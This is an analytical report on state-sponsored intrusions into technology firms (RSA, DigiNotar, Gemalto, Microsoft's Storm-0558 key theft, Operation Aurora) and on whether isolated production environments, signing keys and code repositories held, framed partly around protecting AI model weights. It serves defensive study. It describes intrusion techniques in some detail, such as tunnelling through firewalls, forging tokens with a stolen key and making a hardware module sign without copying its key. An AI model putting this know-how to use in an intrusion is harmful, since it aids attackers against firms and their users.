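# Whether isolated production environments held against state intruders in technology-firm breaches

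## What separation means and how to judge whether it held

Technology companies generally keep their most valuable systems apart from the office network, where staff read email. These systems include the signing keys used to mark a login or software update as genuine, the company's program code, the servers that turn the code into products, and the live services that hold customers' data. A separation is any technical barrier meant to stop someone in the office network from reaching such a system, and the protected side is an isolated environment. Companies separate these systems because they assume that an attacker will eventually trick an employee, and that this first success should not give access to everything else.

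State intruders are the hardest test of whether an isolated environment holds, because they can spend months or years on one target. In this report, the term means hacking groups that a government or a credible investigator attributes to a state. Between 2009 and late 2026, companies, governments and outside investigators published accounts of such intrusions into technology firms. These accounts are now also relevant to developers of the most capable AI systems, who plan to keep their model weights in isolated environments because anyone who copies the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, can run the model.

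### The layout of a technology firm

Corporate IT is the internet-connected network and accounts that staff use for everyday work. Microsoft, describing how it protects its administrators, defines an ordinary corporate account as one without elevated privileges, used to open shared documents, send email and browse the web. These activities bring in material from strangers, which makes corporate IT the natural place for an intruder to start.

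Programmers also work in engineering systems. The source repository stores the company's code and its change history, and the build system turns that code into the signed software that customers install. Finished software runs in the production environment, the systems that deliver the live service and hold customers' data. Signing keys and other authentication secrets are stored in a key store, which may be part of production or have its own barrier.

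These parts need connections between them to do their jobs. Administrators need a way into production. According to Microsoft's *Identity and access management overview*, staff in the company's data centres have no logical access to the online services that run there, so engineers elsewhere manage everything remotely. Deployment moves new software from the build system into production. Debugging moves data the other way, because engineers want to use their usual tools to examine the "crash dump", a snapshot of memory that a crashed program can leave. Backups create a second copy of the data they protect.

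Intruders can also get in through suppliers, because build systems download software packages that outsiders wrote, and through newly acquired companies, which bring their own computers. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and private experts, warns in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that attackers may see a smaller acquired firm as a way into its parent.

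### Kinds of separation, from weakest to strongest

The minimum form of separation is to give administrators separate accounts for office and production work. Microsoft says its staff once used a single username and password for development, test and production systems, so an intruder who stole that password could get into all three. Separate accounts stop an intruder who has only the office password, but they do little against one who controls the computer on which an administrator types both passwords. Microsoft's *Securing devices as part of the privileged access story* explains that whoever controls a device can impersonate its users or steal their credentials for later use. A server is therefore only as secure as the computers that staff use to administer it, according to Microsoft's *Configure Privileged Access Workstations*.

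Network separation puts a firewall between office computers and protected systems, so an infected laptop cannot simply connect to a production server. Many older corporate networks had a firewall only at the outer edge, with servers and staff computers side by side within it. The Australian Signals Directorate, a signals intelligence and cyber security agency, advises dividing networks to limit "lateral movement", an intruder's progress from one machine to the next. But a firewall has to let legitimate work through, and an intruder using a stolen administrator account on a permitted path looks much like the account's owner. Microsoft now calls architectures that rely on firewalls and virtual private networks insufficient for its workforce. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends "zero trust" in its *Zero trust architecture design principles*. This approach assumes the network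 is hostile and checks every request against an access policy, wherever it comes from.

Dedicated administrator workstations address the risk of using one computer for both administration and everyday work. They run only approved software, connect only to a short list of web addresses and don't let users reconfigure them. In the strictest configuration Microsoft recommends to customers, the workstation has no email or general web browsing, so administrators need a second computer for both. Microsoft says its own administrators use a slightly looser setup, in which each carries one laptop with a locked-down environment for administration and a virtual machine (a simulated computer) for email and documents. This is more convenient, but the separation then depends partly on the boundary between the two environments.

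Companies usually combine these workstations with time-limited access. Engineers on Microsoft's online services have no standing privileges in production. To repair something, an engineer requests specific rights through a tool called Lockbox, which rejects requests outside the engineer's role and sends the rest to a reviewer. Any rights granted expire automatically. According to Microsoft's description of administrator protection, they normally last four to eight hours, and a thief with an administrator's smartcard and PIN would still have to get through the approval process. An intruder already on the administrator's machine when the approval arrives would not face that obstacle. The number of administrators also matters, and Microsoft's support team serves more than 40,000 of them, according to the same description.

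A hardware security module (HSM) protects a key even from people who have reached the system around it. NIST's *Hardware Security Module (HSM)*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, defines it as a physical device that safeguards keys and performs cryptographic processing. The key is protected because this processing happens inside the module. When a program sends data to be signed, the module computes the signature and returns only that. A correctly configured HSM thus stops an intruder from copying the key in usable form, but an intruder who controls an authorised program can still request signatures.

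Keys can also exist outside the module. TechTarget's *hardware security module (HSM)* lists backup as a normal stage of a key's life and allows encrypted copies on external media, so the protection depends on how those copies are handled. The Cyber Safety Review Board concedes that traditional HSMs may not be viable at some scales, and in that case asks for isolated key storage that releases keys as little as possible. An HSM suits a key because a key is small and does one narrow job. A source repository that thousands of programmers read and edit every day cannot work behind such an interface.

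The strongest form of separation is a network with no outside connection, often called an air gap. An intruder in corporate IT then has no network path into it. The remaining routes are the people who cross between the two and the things they carry, such as software updates, replacement equipment and storage devices. A live internet service cannot operate this way, because its customers have to reach it. Microsoft's "high-risk environment", which hosts its tools for administrators, is partly isolated. It runs in a secure data centre and does not depend on external systems, teams or services, but administrators still reach it over a network from their special workstations, so it is heavily restricted rather than disconnected.

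### Microsoft's isolated production environment

Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), written after a state intruder obtained one of the company's signing keys, describes both sides of one such barrier. Employees in the isolated production environment undergo background checks and use dedicated accounts, secure workstations and hardware tokens to sign in. Controls there block email, conferencing, web research and other collaboration tools. The corporate environment also requires secure sign-in and secure devices, but it allows all of those tools, which Microsoft acknowledges expose staff to phishing and to malware that steals login tokens. Under company policy, key material should therefore not leave production.

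Routine maintenance left a way out of Microsoft's signing environment. Microsoft clarified in a March 2024 correction that its rules had not previously prohibited engineers from moving crash dumps out of that environment for debugging, though they now do. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft had separated its corporate and production environments but had still not protected the key material sufficiently. A description of a barrier should therefore also list everything that staff are allowed to move across it.

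Separation is also a matter of degree. Microsoft's *Securing our future*, a July 2026 progress report on the company's security overhaul, puts "cross-boundary credential isolation" at 98.7 per cent. This measures how far the company has removed passwords, keys and similar secrets that would let an intruder move from one environment to another. An earlier Microsoft update gave the figure as about 94 per cent in April 2025 and about 98 per cent that November. It also said network isolation of the development pipelines was about 89 per cent complete. These are the company's own measurements, and a percentage makes the defences look somewhat stronger than they are, since an intruder needs only one remaining credential that gives useful access.

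The meaning of "production" can vary, even within one company. Microsoft writes that its internal IT organisation now treats all its main environments as production, including development and test systems, whereas in its 2023 account of the key theft it distinguished production from the corporate network. The value of a company's statement that an intruder did not reach production therefore depends on which systems the company counts as production.

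### Six ways an intrusion can end

Suppose an invented firm, Quillmere, sells accounting software and signs every update with a single key. A state intruder sends a Quillmere engineer a convincing email and gains control of the engineer's office laptop and corporate account. The breach can then end in six ways, depending on how Quillmere has arranged its systems and what its investigators can establish.

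| Outcome | Meaning | What happens to Quillmere's key |
|---|---|---|
| Held | The intruder was in corporate IT, and investigators found no access to the protected asset. | The intruder reads the engineer's email and tries the gateway to the key store without success. Investigators find no sign-in beyond it. |
| Crossed | The intruder entered the isolated environment through a connection that existed. | The intruder waits for the engineer to open an approved administrator session, follows it into the key store and copies the key. |
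| Leaked out | The asset or a copy had left the isolated environment, and the intruder took it from a weaker place. | An administrator once saved a backup of the key on an office file server. The intruder copies it there and never approaches the key store. |
| Used in place | The intruder made the protected asset work without copying it. | The key stays in an HSM. The intruder plants code in the build system, which sends the altered update to the HSM for signature as usual. |
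| No separation | Corporate IT could reach the asset by design. | The key sits in a shared folder that any engineer can open from an office laptop. |
| Undetermined | The investigation never established how the intruder reached the asset. | Customers receive a malicious update with a valid signature, and Quillmere no longer has the logs from the months that matter. |

Each label describes what happened to one asset, so a single intrusion can receive several. If an intruder enters an isolated build system to get a malicious update signed, the build system is labelled "crossed" and the signing key "used in place." The labels also affect what a case can show about barriers. A "no separation" case cannot show whether barriers work, because the firm had not built one. In a "leaked out" case, the barrier may have worked as designed while someone carried the asset around it, and a stronger barrier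 would not have helped.

### Why "no evidence of access" is weaker than "no access"

The conclusion that separation held rests on a company finding no evidence of access, and such findings vary greatly in strength. The company can search only the records it has. Those records may not cover the system in question or may no longer go back to the relevant weeks, and an intruder with enough privileges may have altered them.

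A log search that finds nothing is stronger evidence against access when the logs were more likely to show it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that investigators begin by thinking it equally likely that the intruder did or did not reach the key store. If the logs would show such access 19 times out of 20, an empty search lowers its probability from one half to about 5 per cent. If the logs would show it only half the time, the probability falls only to one third, yet the company could report the result in the same words.

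The theft of Microsoft's key shows that finding no evidence of a breach does not prove that separation held. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that Microsoft found no evidence of a breach in the perimeter of its signing system, although an intruder was by then using a key belonging to that system. Microsoft also lacked the logs to determine how or when the key was stolen. The Board later recommended that cloud providers log all access to such keys and keep the logs for as long as a key is in active use and at least two years after it expires, with ten years or more for some high-value records. By November 2025, Microsoft had a two-year retention policy, and a little over 72 per cent of its services fully complied with its standard logging format.

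A finding that separation held deserves more confidence when the published account identifies which logs were examined and what period they covered, and still more when someone other than the victim examined them. The intruder's aim also matters. A group that sought a few executives' email and got it may never have tried to enter production. Its absence there would then be weak evidence that the barrier could have stopped a determined attempt.

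### Which intrusions count

An intrusion counts as a case here only if the victim is a technology firm and someone has named a state intruder or suspected one on stated grounds. Other victims, such as ministries and banks, seldom have a technology firm's arrangement of repositories, build systems and live services. The Cyber Safety Review Board's profile of Storm-0558, Microsoft's name for the group that used its key, gives examples of grounds for attribution. Microsoft recognised infrastructure that it associated with the group, the group's past targets matched Chinese intelligence interests, and two US agencies judged the campaign consistent with a state's capabilities. Cases with weaker attribution are labelled "suspected".

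The last condition is that the company, a government, a court or an outside investigator has published an account of how far the intruder got. The account can be incomplete, because the label "undetermined" covers investigations that ended without an answer, but a mere announcement that a breach took place is not enough to assign any label. This rule leaves out intrusions that nobody noticed or disclosed, which limits what a count of the remaining cases can prove.

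## Signing keys and authentication secrets

### Why a state steals keys

Stealing one signing key can give an intelligence service more than years of separate break-ins, because of how online services recognise their users. When someone signs in to a hosted mail service, the provider's identity system checks the password and issues a token, a short message that names the user, signed with a private key. The mail service never receives the password. It checks the signature with the matching public key and opens the mailbox if the signature is valid. Anyone who has copied the private key can therefore write a token in any user's name and sign it on their own computer. They need no password, the user gets no request to confirm the login, and the identity system has no record of the token because it never issued it.

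Phone networks also depend on small secrets. Each SIM card shares a 16-byte key with the operator's network, and the two use it to encrypt calls. According to The Intercept (2015), which published leaked British and US intelligence documents, an agency with these keys can decrypt calls without asking the operator or a court and without leaving a trace on the operator's network. It can also read traffic it recorded before it had the keys. In 2010 the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ collected 300,000 keys for Somali phones. Together they would take up less than five megabytes, and a theft of that size is hard to notice in a company's outgoing traffic.

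The owner of a signing key can limit the damage from a theft through key rotation, which means replacing the key at intervals and then refusing anything signed with the old one. A thief can use a stolen key only until the next change. Model weights can't be protected this way, because a copied model keeps working whatever its developer does. Rotation is fairly easy when the key sits on a few servers, but difficult when the secret is inside hardware that customers already carry.

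### RSA, 2011

RSA, a US security company, sold a product called SecurID to organisations that wanted more than a password at login. Each user carried a fob. As Ladkin explained in *The RSA Hack, Ten Years On* (2021), the fob shows a six-digit number that changes about once a minute. The digits look random, but the fob calculates them, and the customer's login system runs the same calculation and compares the results. Each fob has its own secret number, the seed, so the calculation amounts to this:

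code = f(seed, current time)

Every fob uses the same method to calculate its codes from a seed and the time, so the seed is the only secret. A thief with the seeds could calculate every code the fobs would ever show. The thief would still need a user's password and need to know whose fob each seed belonged to, but customers had bought SecurID because passwords get stolen.

*The Full Story of the Stunning RSA Hack Can Finally Be Told*, by Andy Greenberg in WIRED (2021), describes how RSA stored the seeds. Greenberg wrote it after ten-year confidentiality agreements had expired and former staff could talk. RSA kept the seeds on a single, well-protected server that it called the "seed warehouse". Tens of millions of people in governments, armed forces, defence contractors and banks relied on the seeds to log in.

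RSA's seed warehouse was on the manufacturing side of the company. Only one server on the internet-connected network could reach it, through a firewall that blocked all other connections, according to an RSA incident responder named Leetham. A reader quoted Leetham from Greenberg's article in a comment under Schneier's *The Story of the 2011 RSA Hack* (2021), and called the design "air-gapped and back-doored at the same time". That description is a little unfair, since a firewall with one permitted connection is much stronger than an open network. But it is not an air gap, and it could protect the warehouse only as well as RSA protected that server. Customers' login systems also needed copies of the seeds, which would explain why RSA had the link.

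Leetham traced the intruders' activity to the seeds, according to the article as reposted by the security site HITB. Former insiders told Levi, in the podcast *RSA Breach*, that an employee had already noticed sensitive data leaving RSA's servers. If the firewall worked as Leetham described, the linked server was the only network route to the warehouse, so the intruders very probably went through it.

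The data stolen from RSA was encrypted, and Levi describes managers who for a time could not tell whether the intruders also had the key to decrypt it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and the defence contractor Lockheed Martin later claimed that Chinese intelligence had used the seeds, which would mean the encryption had not protected them. Pixel Envy's *Inside the 2011 RSA Breach*, a commentary on Greenberg's article, treats this claim as an example of how hard attribution can be.

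The evidence that a state was responsible is stronger than the evidence for how the seeds were used. RSA blamed a nation state in October 2011, and Google's threat analysts later linked the intrusion to the group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board. The same analysts linked that group to the 2009 intrusion into Google. The evidence for the intruders' route is weaker because it depends on what people at RSA remembered ten years later. On that evidence, the outcome for the seed warehouse is "crossed".

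### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company that browsers trusted to vouch for websites. A website presents browsers with a certificate, a file that links the site's name to its public key and is signed by an authority. Someone with a false certificate for Google can pose as Google to any browser that trusts the authority that signed it. DigiNotar also issued certificates for Dutch government services, so its signing keys mattered to the state too.

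*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the Dutch security firm Fox-IT's final investigation report, found that DigiNotar had divided its network into 24 segments. Buffer zones separated most of them from the internet. Eight servers ran the certificate authorities, and a networked hardware security module held the private keys. All of this equipment was in a physically secured room and on a segment called Secure-net, which had no direct connection from the internet. But DigiNotar had not strictly defined or enforced its zones, and its firewall had many exceptions for traffic between them.

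On 17 June 2011 the intruder broke into public web servers in the outer buffer zone. By 29 June they had taken over machines in the office segment, Office-net, and on 1 July they entered Secure-net. In both inner segments, investigators recovered tools for building tunnels, which carry a forbidden connection inside a permitted one. The intruder ran remote desktop sessions through these tunnels and could work on the certificate servers without entering the locked room that held them.

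SANS's *Updated DigiNotar SSL incident response report* summarised Fox-IT's interim findings. Fox-IT found that all of DigiNotar's certificate servers belonged to one Windows domain, so a single username and password gave access to every one of them. The password was weak enough for an attacker to guess by brute force. Fox-IT also saw strong indications that the company's management network could reach the servers.

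The HSM was a further obstacle. An intruder who controlled a certificate server could issue a certificate only while the matching private key was active in the HSM, and staff activated keys with smartcards. DigiNotar could not produce records of when staff had done this, but Hoogstraaten and colleagues inferred from server logs that some keys had been active for routine work. Certificate authorities regularly publish a signed list of the certificates they have cancelled, and a server can sign this list only while its key is active. The logs of some servers showed that they had created such lists automatically. The intruder could therefore use the HSM to sign false certificates without copying a key.

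The first attempts to issue false certificates came on 2 July, and the first success came on 10 July. Investigators identified 531 false certificates and warned that there might be more. One certificate authority, which issued certificates for electronic payments in shops, may have escaped misuse. Its smartcard was reportedly in a vault throughout the intrusion, and if its key was also inactive, nobody could have used it. Retrieving a card from a vault is inconvenient for staff who sign often, which is presumably why companies leave keys active.

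DigiNotar's records were not reliable enough to show the extent of the damage. The company noticed the problem on 19 July, when a routine test that staff had repaired found certificates that did not match the administrative records. Staff revoked the false certificates they knew of and believed they had contained the incident. But the logs were stored on servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder had deleted or altered database records. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that the absence of suspicious entries did not prove that nothing had happened.

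DigiNotar had missed at least one certificate, which covered Google's sites. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted a warning that the Chrome browser had displayed. Chrome runs an extra check on Google's own certificates. By then someone had been using the certificate for weeks to intercept traffic between Iranian users and Google. Investigators counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95 per cent of them in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether, and a court declared it bankrupt on 20 September.

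The evidence that the intruder was in Iran is strong. They normally worked through intermediary computers, but they once connected directly to a DigiNotar web server by mistake, exposing an Iranian IP address, and corrected the mistake within seconds. The same address appears in the logs of one of the intermediary computers and in eight test queries about a false Yahoo certificate.

The evidence that the Iranian government was behind the DigiNotar breach is only circumstantial. Hoogstraaten and colleagues name no government and leave open whether the intruder was one person or several. They also found a signature that had appeared in an earlier breach of Comodo, another certificate company. iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt* reported that a hacker had claimed the Comodo breach. The purpose suggests a state, since few private hackers would have a use for the email of some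 300,000 Iranians. Yet the investigators thought the attacker had probably redirected users by feeding forged answers to the servers that look up web addresses, which does not require control of the country's internet providers. DigiNotar is therefore a case of a suspected state intruder. The certificate servers count as "crossed" and the signing keys as "used in place".

### Gemalto, 2010–11

Gemalto, a Dutch-registered company, made about two billion SIM cards a year for some 450 phone operators. It burned a secret key onto each card's chip and sent a copy to the operator. The operator's network needed the key to recognise the phone, so the key could not stay in one protected place.

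GCHQ and the NSA targeted copies of SIM keys as manufacturers sent them to phone operators. Documents published by The Intercept describe analysts reading the private email of staff at both kinds of company and watching for large batches of keys. Many manufacturers sent these batches by email or ordinary file transfer, with encryption that GCHQ could break or occasionally with none. In one two-week trial in early 2010, GCHQ collected nearly 8,000 keys from the accounts of 130 people. In another, it collected 85,000 from six email addresses. Its automated method failed against Pakistani networks, and the agency thought they might have started transferring keys more securely.

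GCHQ had also planted malware on several of Gemalto's own computers, and one slide in the documents includes the claim "believe we have their entire network". If that was literally true, GCHQ's access included the systems that generated the keys.

Gemalto disputed this in a 2015 statement on its investigations, published six days after The Intercept's article. The company accepted that the two agencies had probably attacked it but found that they had breached only its office networks. It reported that someone had tried to spy on the office network at a French site in June 2010, and that forged emails had carried malicious attachments to a customer a month later. Someone had also tried several times to get into the computers of employees who dealt with customers. Gemalto wrote that it did not store SIM keys on the office networks. It said that the networks that handled the keys were isolated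 from one another and had no connection to the outside, and that it had detected no breach there.

That finding deserves limited confidence. The company spent about a week examining its own records for events almost five years old. Paul Beverly, a Gemalto executive vice president, had earlier told The Intercept that the company's security team could find no trace of the hacks. Windows Central's *Gemalto denies 'massive theft' of SIM card encryption keys* quotes a critic who accused Gemalto of having "dramatically underplayed" the targeting of the company and its employees. Monitoring tools that caught two intrusions in 2010 could have missed a third, and Gemalto conceded that the leading state agencies have far more resources than ordinary criminals.

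The leaked documents give Gemalto some support, though. In 2011 GCHQ began an operation against Gemalto staff in France and Poland, partly to get into the French headquarters and reach "core data repositories", and partly to find communications that could lead into the factories where Gemalto wrote keys onto chips. GCHQ would have had less reason to plan this if it already had access to the entire network. Gemalto also pointed out that it had never sold cards to four of the twelve operators in the documents, including the Somali one, and that SIM suppliers accounted for only 38 of the 1,719 key exchanges listed there. Most of the keys GCHQ collected in these trials probably came from other companies' email.

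Gemalto confirmed that it was using its secure transfer system with Pakistani operators at the time, which is consistent with GCHQ's failure there. The company said the system was standard practice and that only rare exceptions to it could have led to theft.

Accounts differ on how useful a stolen SIM key was. Gemalto maintained that the keys exposed only calls on older, second-generation networks, and that most cards in the targeted countries were prepaid and lasted three to six months. A card's short life limits how long its key is useful, much as rotation does for a signing key, but it doesn't protect calls that an agency has already recorded. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, told The Intercept that newer networks were harder to attack in other ways, which made their keys essential to an eavesdropper.

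The outcome for the isolated networks where Gemalto made the keys is "held", but this rests only on Gemalto's own account. The outcome for keys in transit to operators is "leaked out", although the documents do not establish how many of those keys were Gemalto's.

### Microsoft, 2021–23

In June 2023 security staff at the US State Department noticed unusual access to its mailboxes because the department paid extra for a detailed log and had written its own alert to monitor it. Microsoft first assumed that someone had stolen passwords or infected devices. After ten days it realised that the intruder was presenting tokens that carried a genuine Microsoft signature but had not come from its identity system. The intruder, Storm-0558, had made them with a stolen key. It reached mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, including those of the US commerce secretary and the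 ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board.

#### An old key that opened too much

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail, and it should have stopped working by 2023. Microsoft had automated key rotation for its business customers but still replaced consumer keys manually and infrequently. During a rotation, every service must be updated to accept the new key before the old one stops working, or users cannot sign in. In 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to manual rotation, Microsoft stopped rotating consumer keys entirely. It had planned to retire the 2016 key that March but delayed, and it had no automatic alert to warn staff that an old key was still active. The Board concluded that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had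 continued manual rotation, finished automating it or set up such an alert.

A consumer key should also have given access only to consumer mail. Microsoft traced the failure to September 2018, when it began publishing the public keys for consumer and business accounts at one shared address because customers wanted applications that worked with both. From then on, a program had to check both that a token's signature was genuine and that the key was valid for that type of account. Microsoft's code library checked only the signature, and its documentation told developers which keys to accept for which accounts. When Exchange Online, the hosted email service, moved to the shared address in 2022, its developers assumed that the library made both checks. Exchange Online would then find the consumer key among the published keys, confirm the signature and give access to a government mailbox.

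Together, the two faults let Storm-0558 access essentially any Exchange Online account. Wiz, a cloud security company, concluded that the key could also have signed tokens for many other applications, although Microsoft was confident that Storm-0558 had used it only for email. Microsoft does not know when the group discovered the missing check but suspects it did so by trial and error.

After Microsoft revoked the key, the intruder tried and failed to make new tokens, then turned to phishing. Because no legitimate system still used the key, investigators could attribute any remaining use to the intruder.

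#### The search for how the key got out

Storm-0558 had been inside Microsoft's corporate network two years earlier. Microsoft believes the group compromised the computer of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a 5G technology company, before Microsoft bought the company in 2020. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer a corporate account, which the engineer used on the infected machine. The group captured a login token and replayed it to impersonate the engineer. Between April and August 2021, it searched internal documents for information about identity systems and the management of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform.

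In September 2023 Microsoft explained how this could have given the intruders the key. The consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021 and left a crash dump. The software should have removed any secrets from the dump, but a race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of events, left the key in. Microsoft's scanners did not detect it, and staff moved the dump from the isolated production network to a debugging environment on the corporate network, where scanners missed it again. The engineer's account had access to that environment. Microsoft had no logs of the theft but called this the most probable route.

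Microsoft had never found a crash dump containing the key, so its account does not make the case a clear example of "leaked out". In November 2023 it told the Board that it had realised the account was wrong soon after publishing it, but it did not publish a correction until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. In the correction, Microsoft also changed its explanation of the race condition, saying it had affected whether the dump could leave the signing environment, not whether the dump contained the key. Microsoft had told the Board that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers who thought the cause was known could not judge the risk properly. Microsoft also could not tell whether the same route was still open, because it did not know how it had lost the key.

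Microsoft looked well beyond the crash-dump theory and drew up 46 hypotheses, ranging from an insider stealing the key when Microsoft created it to an adversary breaking the encryption with a quantum computer. For each hypothesis, teams tried to prove how the theft could have happened, that it could no longer happen that way, and that Microsoft would detect it if it did. This work was still going on nine months after the discovery.

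Microsoft still thinks the most likely explanation is that operational errors let key material leave the signing environment and that the intruder then found it through the engineer's account. The evidence for this is thin. According to the Board, Microsoft has no direct evidence linking the two intrusions and connects them because it knows of no other intrusion by Storm-0558 in its network. The Board also reports that Microsoft no longer considered the crash-dump theory more probable than the others. The Board could not rule out that the group had taken other keys.

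The outcome for the signing key is "undetermined". The intruder was in corporate IT in 2021 and had the key by May 2023, but the Board's review found no evidence of how the key got from the signing system to the intruder.

### Designing for a stolen key

The other large US cloud providers had prepared for key theft. The Board found that they had redesigned their identity systems after the 2009 campaign against Google and other firms. Google now relies as far as possible on tokens that it records in a database when it issues them, so a forged token has no entry there even if its signature is valid. Google also automated key rotation where it could and shortened the life of tokens that it does not record. Amazon Web Services gives each user or role separate credentials and derives signing keys from them so that each signature authorises only one action. Oracle requires a separate pair of keys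 for each customer.

The Board used these practices to draw up eight measures, each already used by at least one major provider, and compared them with what Microsoft had.

| Measure | Microsoft at the time of the intrusion | Effect on an intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Record each token at issue and check the record on use | Accepted tokens it had not issued | A forged token fails |
| Rotate keys automatically and often, for example monthly | Had paused manual rotation and left the 2016 key active | A stolen key soon stops working |
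| Use a separate key for each customer | Used one key for all consumers and, through the flaw, for businesses | A stolen key opens one customer's data |
| Tie each token to a request or session | Used tokens that worked for whoever presented them | A stolen token fails elsewhere |
| Use the same code to check tokens everywhere | Used a variety of code libraries | Missing checks become less likely |
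| Isolate key storage, with HSMs where feasible | Separated its environments but protected the key too little | The key is harder to copy |
| Link all tokens from one login in customers' logs | Did not show the links to customers | Victims can trace the activity |
| Put a private marker in each token | Had no alert for tokens that departed from its own format | A forgery without the marker raises an alarm |

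Only isolated storage makes the key harder to steal. The other seven measures limit what a thief can do with it or make the theft easier to notice. But checking every token against a database does not work for outside services that rely on a provider's logins, and an intruder may learn to copy a private marker. The Board based its descriptions of Google, Amazon and Oracle on meetings with those companies, so they are evidence of how the systems were designed, not of how they performed against state intruders.

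Microsoft began with its identity signing keys. SecurityWeek reported that the company originally planned to move them into hardware security modules (HSMs) and "confidential computing", which keeps data encrypted in memory while a program uses it. In September 2024 Microsoft announced that its consumer and business identity systems now generated, stored and automatically rotated their keys with its HSM service, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*. The consumer system had previously lacked automatic rotation.

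Moving the signing software took longer. By April 2025 Microsoft had transferred the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines and was doing the same for Entra ID, its identity system for businesses. It had also added protections after its own staff attacked the system as a test. By November it had moved about 95 per cent of the virtual machines that sign Entra ID tokens, according to Microsoft's *Secure Future Initiative what's new*. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) acknowledges that the company now has less time to deal with remaining weaknesses, because attackers are using the most capable AI models to find and combine flaws faster.

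These repairs make the crash-dump scenario much less likely. A key that stays in an HSM does not appear in a crashed program's memory, and a confidential virtual machine encrypts its memory. The repairs would do less against an intruder who controlled the signing service, as DigiNotar's intruder controlled the certificate servers. Microsoft also cannot show that it has closed the route Storm-0558 took. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News' *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing* (2025), Charlie Bell, then Microsoft's head of security, said the changes help against the methods "that we suspect the actor used".

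## Source code repositories

### Why code sits close to the office network

Source code is harder to isolate than a signing key because hundreds or thousands of engineers work on it every day. They often do so on the same laptops they use for email, and many keep working copies there.

Some companies deliberately open their code to staff. Microsoft (2020) calls its practice "inner source", meaning that it applies within the company the habits of open-source projects, where anyone can read the code. An engineer can then trace a fault into another team's program without asking for access, but an intruder who takes over that engineer's account can read the same code.

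Companies usually control who can change code more tightly than who can read it. An intruder who can change code can plant a back door in a product. Read access still lets them look for flaws to exploit, learn how the company's systems fit together and who maintains them, and search for passwords and login tokens that programmers have left in the code.

These secrets get into code because a program that connects to a database, for example, needs a password, and the quickest way to supply one is to type it into the program. Deleting the password later does little good, since the repository keeps every earlier version of the code. An intruder who finds a working password may be able to log in to an isolated production system.

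### Google and others, 2009–10

In mid-December 2009 Google detected an attack on its corporate infrastructure that it traced to China. *A new approach to China* (2010), a statement by Google's chief legal officer, said that at least twenty other large companies had been targeted. The campaign became known as Operation Aurora. The Cyber Safety Review Board lists Yahoo, Adobe, Dow Chemical and Morgan Stanley among the victims, but says that only Google both confirmed it was a victim and publicly blamed China. Most public information about Aurora therefore concerns Google.

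Google said the intruders had stolen intellectual property but did not say what kind. KPBS's *Chinese Attack On Google Seen As Cybertheft* (2010) reported that industrial espionage experts took note of the phrase, since intellectual property can include source code. Later evidence also suggests that the intruders wanted code. The Board describes the group believed to be behind Aurora as having a record of stealing source code, breaking into cloud identity systems and forging login tokens.

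Drawing on a briefing from Google, the Board also describes what the group tried to find out:

- where companies kept the source code for account logins, and which engineers worked on it
- how companies deployed their login systems to production
- where and how they managed the keys for login cookies, the small files that keep a user signed in

This is roughly what an intruder would need to get from the office network to the login system. The engineers' names show whose computers to infect, and the deployment process is a possible way into production. The cookie keys could be the most valuable find, because they might let a thief forge logins. Storm-0558, which Google's analysts have linked to the Aurora group, searched Microsoft's internal documents for similar information in 2021.

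Google believed that a primary goal of the attack was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, and that the intruders had failed. They apparently reached only two accounts, where they saw subject lines and details such as creation dates, but not the messages themselves. Google did not explain how they had seen this information. It published these findings only about a month after it detected the attack, while it was still investigating.

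Google found that third parties had routinely been reading mail in dozens of activists' accounts without breaching Google, most likely by using phishing or malware on the activists' computers. Those methods were an easier way for an intelligence service to get the mail if that was all it wanted, which makes the group's interest in login code more striking.

The evidence that a state was responsible has improved since 2010. The day after Google's announcement, Villeneuve wrote in *Google's New Approach* (2010) that the Chinese government's role was unclear. Google's analysts later linked the intruders to Storm-0558, based on at least one entity that connects the two groups. This link strengthens the case because several sources assess that Storm-0558 has ties to the Chinese state.

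The outcome for Google's stolen intellectual property is "undetermined" because Google did not say where it had stored the material or whether any barrier protected it. The contents of Gmail messages are classed as "held" based on Google's statement. How the intruders reached the two accounts' details is also "undetermined".

### Microsoft, 2020–21

In December 2020 Microsoft found malicious software in its network that had arrived through SolarWinds, a supplier of network management software. It then found unusual activity in a small number of staff accounts, one of which had been used to view code in several repositories. Microsoft reported on 31 December that this account did not have permission to change code or engineering systems, and that its investigation confirmed nobody had made changes.

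Microsoft (2021) gave a fuller account in February, when it closed its investigation. The intruders opened the first file in late November. Microsoft detected the intruders in December and secured the accounts, but the intruders kept trying to get back in until early January. In most of the repositories they reached, they searched for particular terms and viewed only a few files.

The intruders had also downloaded code from a small number of repositories. The code included parts of the Azure cloud platform, including security and identity components, and parts of Exchange, Microsoft's email software, and Intune, which companies use to manage staff devices. The Stack reported that the stolen code included details of how Azure authenticates customers. Microsoft's December statement had mentioned only viewing, and by only one account. The disclosure of downloads and a later Microsoft post's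 reference to "some accounts" that viewed code were fairly small changes, but each made the intrusion look worse.

The search terms suggested that the intruders were mainly looking for secrets. Microsoft prohibited secrets in code and enforced the rule with automated tools. After the intrusion, it checked current and older versions of the code and found no live production credentials. It also found no evidence that the intruders had reached production services or customer data, obtained privileged credentials or forged login tokens for its corporate domains.

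The code counts as "no separation", because Microsoft made it readable to staff by design. Production counts as "held", and the evidence for this is stronger than usual because the intruders clearly wanted to go further. They searched for credentials that would have helped them and kept trying after Microsoft locked them out. The separation between reading and changing code also seems to have worked. Still, these are Microsoft's own findings, and it did not list the logs it examined.

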